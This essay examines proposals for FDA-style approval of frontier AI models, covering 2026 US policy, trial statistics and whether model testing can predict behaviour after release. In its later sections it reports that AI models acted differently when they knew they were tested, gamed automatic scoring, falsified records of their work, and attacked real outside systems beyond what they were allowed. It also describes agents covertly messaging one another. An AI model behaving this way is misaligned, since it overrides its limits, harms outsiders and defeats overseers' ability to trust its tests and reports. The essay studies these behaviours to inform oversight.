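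*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit since 5 October. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review the system's decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on.

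The state's approval of this pilot is not a precedent for how the FDA would treat such a product. Software that prescribes directly to patients would not qualify for the decision-support exemption.

The stages resemble the early phases of drug testing, but the numbers are small. If physicians found no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, by the same 3/n rule that applies to side effects. If they found none in 500 patients, the limit would be 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes are minor and a patient can stop the treatment, but it would be far too high for a drug like lithium, which has a narrow safety margin.

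## Proposals to approve frontier AI models as drugs are approved

A company needs the FDA's permission to sell a program that reads mammograms, but no American agency has to approve a frontier AI model before its release. Frontier models are general-purpose models that are among the most capable available. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and search computer systems for weaknesses. Since 2017 various people have proposed an "FDA for AI", but their schemes differ, and many lack the FDA's main source of power over drug companies, which is that they can't sell a new drug until the agency approves it.

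### Compulsory testing and a veto

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a firm must test its product and a regulator uses the results to permit or refuse the next step, such as releasing it. The regulator can have a veto at more than one stage. The FDA, for example, can stop a company from starting trials of a drug in people and from selling the drug afterwards.

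The testing rule depends on the veto, because without it a firm could get bad results and release the product anyway. The veto also depends on the testing rule, without which the regulator would have little evidence to go on. The veto makes firms test more long before any decision, because the regulator usually requires stronger evidence than they would settle for. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones. Even a profitable company will therefore need the regulator's approval again soon, which gives it a reason to behave well.

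Other kinds of regulation have some of these elements without combining them.

| Kind of regulation | What the developer does | Who decides on release | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval regulation | Runs required tests and submits the results | The regulator | New drugs |
| Conformity assessment | Shows that a system meets set standards | Often the developer, once the assessment is complete | High-risk uses under the European Union's AI Act |
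| Disclosure | Publishes its safety plans and reports incidents | The developer | California's SB 53 |
| Audit | Lets an outsider check its work | The developer, unless a law says otherwise | The White House accord of September 2026 |
| Voluntary testing | Offers the government early access | The developer | The executive order of June 2026 |

The European rule comes closest to drug approval, because a company has to complete the assessment before it puts a high-risk system on the market. But for many uses, the company can do the assessment itself. It has to show only that the system meets the standards, whereas a drug company has to persuade FDA reviewers that its drug's benefits outweigh the risks.

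SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). Developers must publish their plans for managing risks, but do not need the state's permission to release a model.

### The first proposals

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued for regulating algorithms partly because they are opaque. He compared the complex drugs that the FDA vets to "black-box algorithms", which suggests that the FDA is a useful model because it has long experience with products that nobody fully understands. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, includes his comparison in a collection of such proposals.

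Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell also wanted trials like those for drugs, but they drew almost the opposite lesson. They wanted to make the "function and application of algorithms transparent" and thought the FDA showed how. This is surprising because the FDA approves drugs whose mechanisms are unknown.

At a Senate hearing on AI in May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommended an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that would weigh the risks and benefits of deploying AI on a large scale. At the same hearing, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He wanted models to pass specific tests before release, such as a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent experts to audit the results.

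Altman proposed behavioural tests, which judge a model by its outputs alone. Neither he nor Marcus recommended requiring an explanation of how a model works before approving it. Marcus would have taken a model's benefits into account, as the drug laws do, whereas Altman's tests covered only dangers.

Two other proposals that year extended oversight back into development. Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one, much as a drug company needs clearance before testing a drug on people. They cited a January 2022 poll in which 52% of respondents supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance. *Safe before Sale*, by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, praised the FDA for overseeing a product from before its design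 until after its sale. This oversight would show a regulator how a developer had built and tested a model, but not necessarily why the model behaves as it does.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) took no position on creating a new agency, and called the "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It argued that the FDA's approach works best for a particular application, such as a tool for screening job applicants, because a regulator can check whether the tool does what its seller claims. It may be impossible to list in advance the possible harms of the general model on which such a tool is built. The institute thought financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, might be a better guide for general models. At a minimum, it wanted developers to document these models, including their training data.

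AI Now also went further than the others by asking that developers "explain how an AI system works". It listed this alongside the problem the system addresses and its benefits, so it may have meant a plain description rather than an account of the model's internal computations. Elsewhere it acknowledged that such an account might be impossible.

### Kapczynski's argument about incentives

AI Now based part of its case on a point made by Amy Kapczynski, a law professor who advised the project. She had written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Companies had to produce evidence to enter the market, so they paid for the research. AI Now suggested that AI developers may similarly understand their models poorly partly because nobody requires them to do the research, and that some have commercial reasons to stay opaque.

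If that is right, a regulator should not treat current knowledge as fixed, and an approval rule might be valuable even if it never blocked a model. AI Now judged that producing information is as important a part of the FDA's work as keeping dangerous products off the market. Drug companies must give the FDA many internal documents, and the agency turns some of them into a form the public can use.

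The history of drugs only partly supports the argument. After 1962, companies ran controlled trials, and doctors learned which drugs worked, at what doses and in which patients. The law required that evidence but didn't require a known mechanism, and many drug labels still don't give an established mechanism. Approval therefore gave companies a much stronger incentive to learn whether drugs worked than to learn how they worked.

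An AI regulator that asked only for behavioural tests would probably get better behavioural tests, but it would give developers little new reason to fund interpretability, the research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. To get explanations, the regulator would have to require or reward them. Under the FDA's 2026 draft guidance, for example, a company with strong evidence of its drug's mechanism may be able to avoid a second trial.

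### From Hassett's remark to the June order

In the spring of 2026, the White House began to consider the idea because of Mythos, a new Anthropic model that could find and exploit security flaws in software. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because of safety concerns. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that the White House was considering an executive order to give the government a formal role in vetting new models.

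On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying such an order. He said models that might create vulnerabilities should be released after "they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Goldman (2026) quotes the remark in full in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. Hassett did not say what would count as proof. His comparison was also loose, since the FDA does not require a drug to be harmless.

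The government was already testing models by agreement with their developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had just signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Gary McGraw, who heads a nonprofit that studies the security of machine learning, told Goldman that this was not enough. His group had counted 23 security risks inside the "black box" of frontier models, where only the developers could manage them, and he wanted regulators to open the box to scrutiny. He was one of the few people that spring who called for examining the inside of the models as well as testing their behaviour.

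The White House soon retreated from Hassett's comparison. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, said that the president would empower innovators rather than bureaucracy. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), even a voluntary order fell through in May, after calls on the day it was to be signed.

On 2 June, President Trump signed a version titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs officials to create classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The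 order therefore contains neither part of approval regulation. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) called section 3(c) the most important clause because it ruled out an FDA for AI.

Ten days later the government stopped a release anyway. Mills reports that on 12 June, after someone reported a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed an export licence to give foreigners access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut both models down worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after negotiations.

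On 3 July Sriram Krishnan, the White House's departing AI adviser, told the *Financial Times*, "There will not be an FDA for AI." According to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, he said an agency that made developers hire a team of lawyers before releasing a model would put "sand in the gears".

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for a regime modelled on aviation instead. Aviation regulators also certify a design before it goes into service, but engineers can usually explain with calculations why a wing will hold, as well as test whether it does. An AI regime that closely followed aviation would therefore require more understanding of a model than one based on drug approval.

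### The accord and the bills in Congress

The administration's next step was an accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September. It contained four commitments but no deadlines, which came on 3 December after a meeting with the government's AI task force. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company has until 31 December to set up its own safety team and engage an outside auditor. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

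These promises are voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline. A company could hire its auditor in December, release a new model in January and receive the auditor's criticisms in the summer.

Several members of Congress want binding rules, though none of their proposals had become law by early December. A Senate draft that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating comes closest to approval regulation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes its terms from a September Reuters report, when no text was public. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court.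 Klobuchar has said that any agreement must also require developers to work with government experts to test their models. The senators have not agreed on how much power the government should have.

Three proposals in the House of Representatives would do less before release:

- The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 18 September, would make developers give the NSA full access to powerful models before release. The NSA would test whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The reported terms make testing compulsory but do not include a veto.
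- The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline, which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presented on 19 November. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.
- A July bill sponsored by Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

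The published descriptions of these four measures include no duty to explain how a model works, and drug law has no such duty for drugs either. But the measures would require much less evidence than drug law does, and none would require a developer to prove that its model is useful.

### The cost of delay

Opponents of an FDA for AI usually begin with the FDA's record. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, from technology policy analyst Neil Chilson's newsletter, responds to Hassett. Its main example is beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. The FDA first approved one of them, propranolol, three years after it became available in Europe, and took about another decade to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The newsletter cites estimates that delays to beta blockers led to thousands of deaths a year. It attributes the delays to the fact that the public blames the FDA when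 an approved drug injures someone, but rarely notices patients who die waiting for a drug.

Ross Marchand, who heads the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, makes a similar argument in the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026). He says the FDA approves about as many new drugs a year as it did a decade ago, though the number of drugs in testing has risen from around 11,000 to more than 14,000. He warns that a cautious AI agency might refuse to approve a model that could save patients' lives because of a hunch that it would sometimes give bad information.

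Marchand's numbers are weak evidence, because approvals also depend on how many of the drugs in testing work. The beta-blocker case is stronger, but trials are the reason doctors can be confident that beta blockers save lives after heart attacks. Encainide and flecainide were also promising heart drugs, and CAST found that they killed people. Some of the time that patients lose to testing is needed to tell drugs that save lives from drugs that kill. The FDA now approves most new drugs on a single pivotal trial, so it is not always too cautious.

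Delay could do more harm with AI than with drugs. Chilson's newsletter says that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models often come and go in 10 to 15 months. It also argues that holding back a general-purpose model could slow progress across the whole economy, rather than in the treatment of one disease. But most of a drug's 10 to 15 years is spent on research and trials. Carpenter and Ezell likewise say that the main cost of approval regulation comes from the experiments done before the decision. Many tests of AI models take only days or weeks, because nobody has to wait for patients to recover or relapse.

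A 30-day review, the maximum access period in the June order, would take up 7 to 10% of the life of a model that lasts 10 to 15 months. A ten-month review, the FDA's usual target for a new drug, would take up most or all of it. A regulator that wanted to approve each model would have to work much faster than the FDA does, and could learn little about harms that take a year to appear.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argues that the United States should avoid even short delays. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, he puts the country's lead at six to nine months and says that "every month counts". A fixed 30-day review would delay each release by a month, but the delays would not add up across models, so the lead would shrink by about one month in total. An open-ended review could shorten it by much more.

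### General-purpose products and free speech

A drug company seeks approval for its drug to treat a particular disease. Chilson's newsletter objects that an AI model has countless uses, most of them safe and many of them valuable, so "proven safe" has no clear meaning for it. AI Now partly agrees, so it would apply FDA-style rules mainly to applications. The American AI Security Act avoids some of this difficulty by testing for a few severe dangers and leaving other uses alone, but a model that passed would be cleared only of those dangers. Rob van der Veer, a software security specialist, told Goldman that governments should test models but that companies should still design their systems "as if the model can still fail".

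The newsletter also raises a constitutional objection. AI models produce text and images, so requiring permission to release one might be a prior restraint on speech, which American courts rarely allow. Supporters have no settled answer. AI Now listed the First Amendment among the questions that any proposal for approval before release would have to resolve.

### Capture by large companies

Approval also tends to favour large companies. They can pay for lawyers and survive a delayed launch, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers often cannot. Supporters of regulation concede much of this. AI Now calls the FDA a clear example of how regulatory hurdles reduce competition, and worries about staff who move between the agency and the industry. It also criticises the fees companies pay towards the FDA's reviews, because they make the agency accountable to those companies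 for its budget.

One remedy is to regulate only the most capable models. The Senate draft would apply to models like those Reuters says Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have, so it would not cover most small developers. But a threshold does not help a start-up about to reach the frontier, which is the company most likely to threaten the incumbents.

Defenders of approval reply that the alternatives are too weak to control large companies. AI Now argues that a regulator has the most power just before a product enters the market, when the company most wants something from it. Even the FDA finds it harder to act afterwards, and big technology firms can treat fines as a business expense. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company that spends billions on its models. Opponents often prefer liability lawsuits or a general duty of care. Carpenter and Ezell answer that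 these can exist alongside approval, as they do for drugs, so their merits do not settle whether approval is also worth having.

### Political abuse

In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that an agency with a veto over AI models could punish companies that the government dislikes. It argued that the risk is greater than with drugs because people use AI to express opinions. Its main evidence was the government's treatment of Anthropic in June, which it said had resulted in "a licensing system in disguise". Anthropic said that officials had helped test the model and assured the company that it was safe, but the government then imposed export controls based on verbal evidence. Outsiders did not know what had made the models too dangerous to release, or what later made them safe enough.

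This is strong evidence that officials can abuse control over releases, but the government acted under export law, without an approval statute. Cato considered the informal system worse in some ways than formal licensing. It opposes FDA-style approval as too slow for AI but credits the FDA with making decisions on technical grounds, under a process that Congress oversees. It wants Congress to write a law with clear criteria, limited to significant risks, that would let companies challenge decisions. The Senate draft's right to go to court would meet part of that last demand.

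A statute alone would not protect the testers from political pressure. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman in May that she feared the administration wanted evaluations as "another political tool". PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, were reporting informally to a White House office. Frances Kelsey could hold up thalidomide in 1960 because her superiors backed her when the manufacturer complained. An AI reviewer who found a serious problem in a popular model would need the same protection from both the company and the White House.

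## Whether AI models meet the conditions that make drug trials informative

Even a reviewer free from political pressure would need tests that predict how a model will behave after release. Drug trials allow such predictions because drugs, companies and patients meet certain conditions. Carpenter and Ezell list several, including a product that the regulator can identify, known ways to measure its risks, and tests that outsiders can observe. They think frontier AI may not meet these conditions yet, but they treat this as an open question that new rules or changes in the industry could settle. The table combines their list with the assumptions behind a controlled trial.

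| Condition | Why a drug trial depends on it |
|---|---|
| The product stays the same | Otherwise the results would not apply to the pills on sale |
| The product has a stated use | Otherwise nobody could choose the right patients or endpoint |
| Test cases resemble real use | The patients in the trial stand in for later patients |
| Investigators can name and count the harms | Reviewers weigh the rate of harm against the benefit |
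| Failures are independent and limited in reach | Each patient counts as separate evidence, and one patient's injury does not spread |
| The regulator sees every test | Otherwise the company could report only its successes |
| The product does not respond to being tested | Otherwise it could act differently once the trial was over |

### A fixed product with a stated use

A frontier model is much easier to alter than a molecule. Carpenter and Ezell point out that further training and the software a company builds around a model can both change how dangerous the model is. Firms other than the developer can make either kind of change. A regulator would have to decide when an altered model counts as a new product and whether a report about one version applies to the others.

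Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's third version of these models since June. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos. A regulator could count the three releases as one product, as three (one per version) or as six (counting Fable and Mythos separately).

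This problem is manageable while the developer runs the model on its own computers. The regulator could approve one version with one set of safeguards and require notice of any change, much as the FDA does with its change control plans for medical software. The problem is much harder to manage once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then modify the model without telling the regulator.

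A regulator could also approve a general-purpose model for particular uses. Doctors sometimes prescribe drugs for uses not on the label, but they are licensed and patients can sue them. Carpenter and Ezell note that comparable institutions for AI are still at an early stage. Anthropic's vetting of Mythos customers resembles the restricted distribution of thalidomide, except that the company makes and enforces the rules itself.

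### Test cases that resemble real use

A company testing a drug for mania can recruit people who have mania. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot draw a sample of its future uses, because nobody knows what they will be. It has to invent test cases, and will tend to find only the problems it thinks to look for. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

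In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had not foreseen misbehaviour this serious from its pre-release tests, which had never included a cybersecurity exercise that both lacked a permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. It has since added such exercises but expects other gaps remain, and it describes building tests that reflect how a model behaves in real use as an open research problem.

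### Consistency across repeated tests

Even on a familiar task, a model can pass a test and then fail a slightly different version of it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions came in 136 groups of four, and the questions in each group differed only in details such as names or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The researchers then estimated how often a model would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each of the four questions in a group four times.

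The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 right for 85.8% of the groups. The last column below shows what the second figure would be if every try had the same independent chance of error.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
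| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |

The models did better than the figures in the last column because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. A model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again, so asking the same question a thousand times provides much less information than asking a thousand different ones.

However, a model's result on one question was a poor guide to its results on similar questions. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group of four similar questions, it usually failed on only one and got the other three right every time. A regulator that tested only one version of each question would miss many of these failures. Different models also tended to fail on the same version. In one group, 15 of the 18 models did, so using a second model to check the first may add little protection.

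The results also depended on how much reasoning a model did before answering, which users can often choose. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 tries right for 80.5% of the groups at a high reasoning setting and for 63.1% at a low one. An approval might therefore have to specify this setting, as a drug label specifies the dose.

These error rates are higher than they would be for ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had failed. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. People gave correct answers to about 91% of the questions they tried. The study measured reliability, not safety, but dangerous behaviour that appears in only one version of a situation would be just as easy to miss.

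### Harms that can be named and counted

Drug reviewers usually know where to look for harm. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, for which researchers have developed standard measurements and statistics. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter 2024), an earlier draft of the same argument, sets a stricter condition, that investigators must be able to list the possible harmful events and estimate the probability of each.

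A regulator of frontier AI may be able to identify a harm, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, without being able to estimate its probability. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. There may also be harms that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell warn against both assuming that nothing can be worse than what has already happened and imposing the strictest rules just because somebody can imagine a catastrophe.

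Drugs also cause unexpected harms, as thalidomide did. But investigators can follow everyone in a trial and detect harms they did not predict, as the CAST investigators did by counting deaths. A model can harm people who never used it, and there is no fixed group to follow.

Incident reports could produce a list of known harms with estimated rates. Carpenter and Ezell expect this to take a long time, because the equivalent systems in medicine have taken decades to develop. They also acknowledge that learning from incidents is a bad plan for the most severe risks, because there may be no way to recover from them.

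### Failures that are independent and limited in reach

The 3/n rule for rare harms is based on patients reacting independently. If one patient's reaction could cause another's, 1,500 patients would provide much less information than if their reactions were independent.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because these agents influenced one another, counting them as 700 separate failures, or estimating the risk as if each had acted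 alone, would be a mistake.

The attack also harmed an outsider before any regulator would have decided whether to allow release. Volunteers in a drug trial accept its risks, and a drug that fails can go unused. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a model can be dangerous during development, and that someone could steal and use a model the developer never released. They therefore raise the possibility of also requiring approval for some stages of development.

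A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring developers to isolate their tests properly and to start with a few agents, as Phase I trials start with a few volunteers. Anthropic believes its own four incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. Better isolation protects outsiders, but it does not show how large numbers of agents would affect one another after release.

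### A regulator who sees every test

A company must file an application with the FDA before it tests a new drug on people, so the agency knows about the trial. AI developers have no comparable general duty. Carpenter and Ezell describe several ways in which a regulator could be misled. It might see only some of a laboratory's tests, see the original model but not a modified one, or never learn that the laboratory exists. It might also see every test and still be wrong because the tests missed the problem.

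Outside access can be limited even when a company cooperates, as it was in the METR investigation. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. The researchers received about 1,300 records of agents' work, which were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR also acknowledged that some of its decisions about the report were affected by a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. A regulator with a legal right to the records would not need an invitation.

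Selective reporting is also a bigger problem for AI than for drugs, because a developer can change the model and test it again. By its own account, Anthropic chose between two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious of its four incidents. One had received extra training meant to teach it to respect limits. The other had not, and it did slightly worse on the company's safety tests, though the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released the second version, which employees found much more usable, and now thinks that leaving out the extra training was a mistake.

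A regulator that saw only the tests of the released version would not have known about the alternative. The regulator could require developers to register important tests in advance and report the results for every serious candidate. Laboratories that hide a model altogether are harder to deal with, but Carpenter and Ezell note that the owners of large data centres may be able to detect the training of a frontier model because it takes so much computing power.

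### A product that does not respond to being tested

Drug trials use blinding because what patients and doctors know about the trial can affect the results. The drug itself, such as a lithium tablet, cannot recognise that it is being tested, but an AI model may be able to, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If the model behaves differently as a result, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in use.

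To use invented numbers, suppose a regulator starts out thinking there is a 90% chance that the model is safe and passes every test, a 5% chance that it is unsafe and fails 1% of tests, and a 5% chance that it is unsafe but behaves well whenever anyone tests it. Enough clean results would nearly rule out the second possibility, but they would not help the regulator tell the first from the third.

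An unsafe model that fails 1% of tests has a probability of 0.99ⁿ of passing n independent tests. After n clean tests, the probability that the model is unsafe but behaves well in tests is therefore

0.05 / (0.90 + 0.05 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.05).

| Clean tests | Safe | Unsafe, fails 1% of tests | Unsafe, but behaves well in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 92.9% | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 94.7% | 0.0002% | 5.3% |
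| 1,000,000 | 94.7% | Practically zero | 5.3% |

If a model passes a thousand tests without a failure, we can almost rule out that it fails 1% of such tests. But these results can't distinguish a safe model from one that behaves well only in tests, because both would pass every time, and more tests of the same kind would not help. The results even make the second kind of model slightly more probable, because they nearly eliminate one of the alternatives.

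The result changes if the model sometimes mistakes a test for real use. Suppose this happens at random in one test in ten, and the model misbehaves in 1% of those cases. The probability that it is unsafe but usually behaves well in tests then falls to 2.0% after 1,000 clean tests and to about 0.04% after 5,000. So the value of behavioural testing depends on how well models recognise tests and what they do when they recognise them.

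### Measurements of evaluation awareness

Researchers usually measure recognition by showing a model a record of a conversation or task and asking whether it came from a test. In 2025 Needham and colleagues did this with 1,000 records and nine frontier models. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best result was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for tasks in which the model worked as an agent.

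*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) improved the method by choosing up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, because a question that worked well on one model could work badly on another. It used 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three companies' closed model families. Google's scores, for example, rose from 0.76 to 0.87.

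These scores are probably an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. The limit is not strict, since a model could hide what it recognises, and Li and colleagues could not check for this. The real-use records came from public sources and may differ from a developer's traffic. The researchers also did not measure whether the models acted on what they recognised.

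Even the best-scoring model makes many errors, so it would mistake some tests for real use. But a cautious model might misbehave only when it was almost certain that nobody was testing it, so testers would need extremely convincing tests to catch it. Such a model would also do less harm in ordinary use, at least until it met a situation that was unmistakably real.

Developers also look for signs of awareness of being tested in a model's written reasoning, and report what they find in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests and risks. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2025 that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested had risen from 20% to 80% during training. For a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic did not publish full results for one set of extreme scenarios, which included opportunities for blackmail, because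 the model had often said that it was being tested (system card, quoted in Willison 2025). The company did not trust those results to represent how the model would behave in a real situation of that kind.

Counting how often a model says it is being tested misses awareness that it does not mention. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal computations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic said the model had significant awareness of being tested and did not always put it into words.

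Anthropic used interpretability tools to look inside the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 for awareness that it was being tested. An investigator examined records of the model's behaviour in simulated situations, and a judge scored each record from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that treating the situation as a test had influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post objects that Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a regulator cannot tell how far to discount the test results.

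*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect directly by giving models a task with a tempting dishonest shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. Telling models about the test would therefore have led it to understate Fable 5.2's cheating on this task by a factor of about five. The work took only a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. It covers one task, and telling a model about a test is not the same as leaving it to notice. But the two versions differed by only one sentence, so the comparison isolates the effect of that sentence well.

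### Models that treated real systems as simulated

Evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. This seems to have happened in Anthropic's four incidents. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. In July, Anthropic said the models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise.

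By September Anthropic thought this explanation was too generous. It had rerun the most serious incident from chosen points, changing the evidence Mythos 5 saw. Clearer signs that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed the original evidence, one piece at a time, to copies of the model that had not worked on the task. They were much more likely to think it came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue, and that the company's July account had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

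By contrast, in another case that Anthropic examined closely, the model correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. Another model tested whether its surroundings were real, reached the wrong answer, and stopped when it discovered the mistake. So a regulator cannot dismiss bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought it was only a test, because the model may make the same assumption in real use.

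Anthropic then built a simulation to see how other models would behave in a similar situation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to interpret because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly described some part of the situation as fake. The improvement in the newer models is encouraging, but the simulation cannot show what they would do in a situation they believed was real.

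After these incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misbehaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty.

The agents in the OpenAI test responded to testing differently. METR concluded that they had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. They wrongly expected the scoring system to check how they had reached their answers, so some also looked for ways to falsify the records of their work. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

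Drug trials that rely on surrogate endpoints have a related weakness, but a drug cannot try to find out what the endpoint is. If an AI model tries to find out how it is scored, a high score may show only that it has learned to satisfy the scoring system. A regulator could keep the scoring method secret and protect the records, but it could not assume that the model would ignore them.

### How far better testing and monitoring can help

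Making tests more realistic addresses the problem most directly. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI proposed taking real conversations, removing the model's last reply and having the new model write its own. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages and still found traces of the original model in the conversations, which might help a model notice that something was odd. They recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how easily models recognise it as a test. A regulator could require this immediately and give less weight to tests that models easily recognise.

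Imperfect tests can still be useful. In the example with three possibilities, it was enough for one test in ten to pass as real. But long tasks are difficult to simulate, and Anthropic expects this to get harder as models become more capable. It also warns that a model may recognize a simulation, for example if messages supposedly from people read as though an AI model wrote them.

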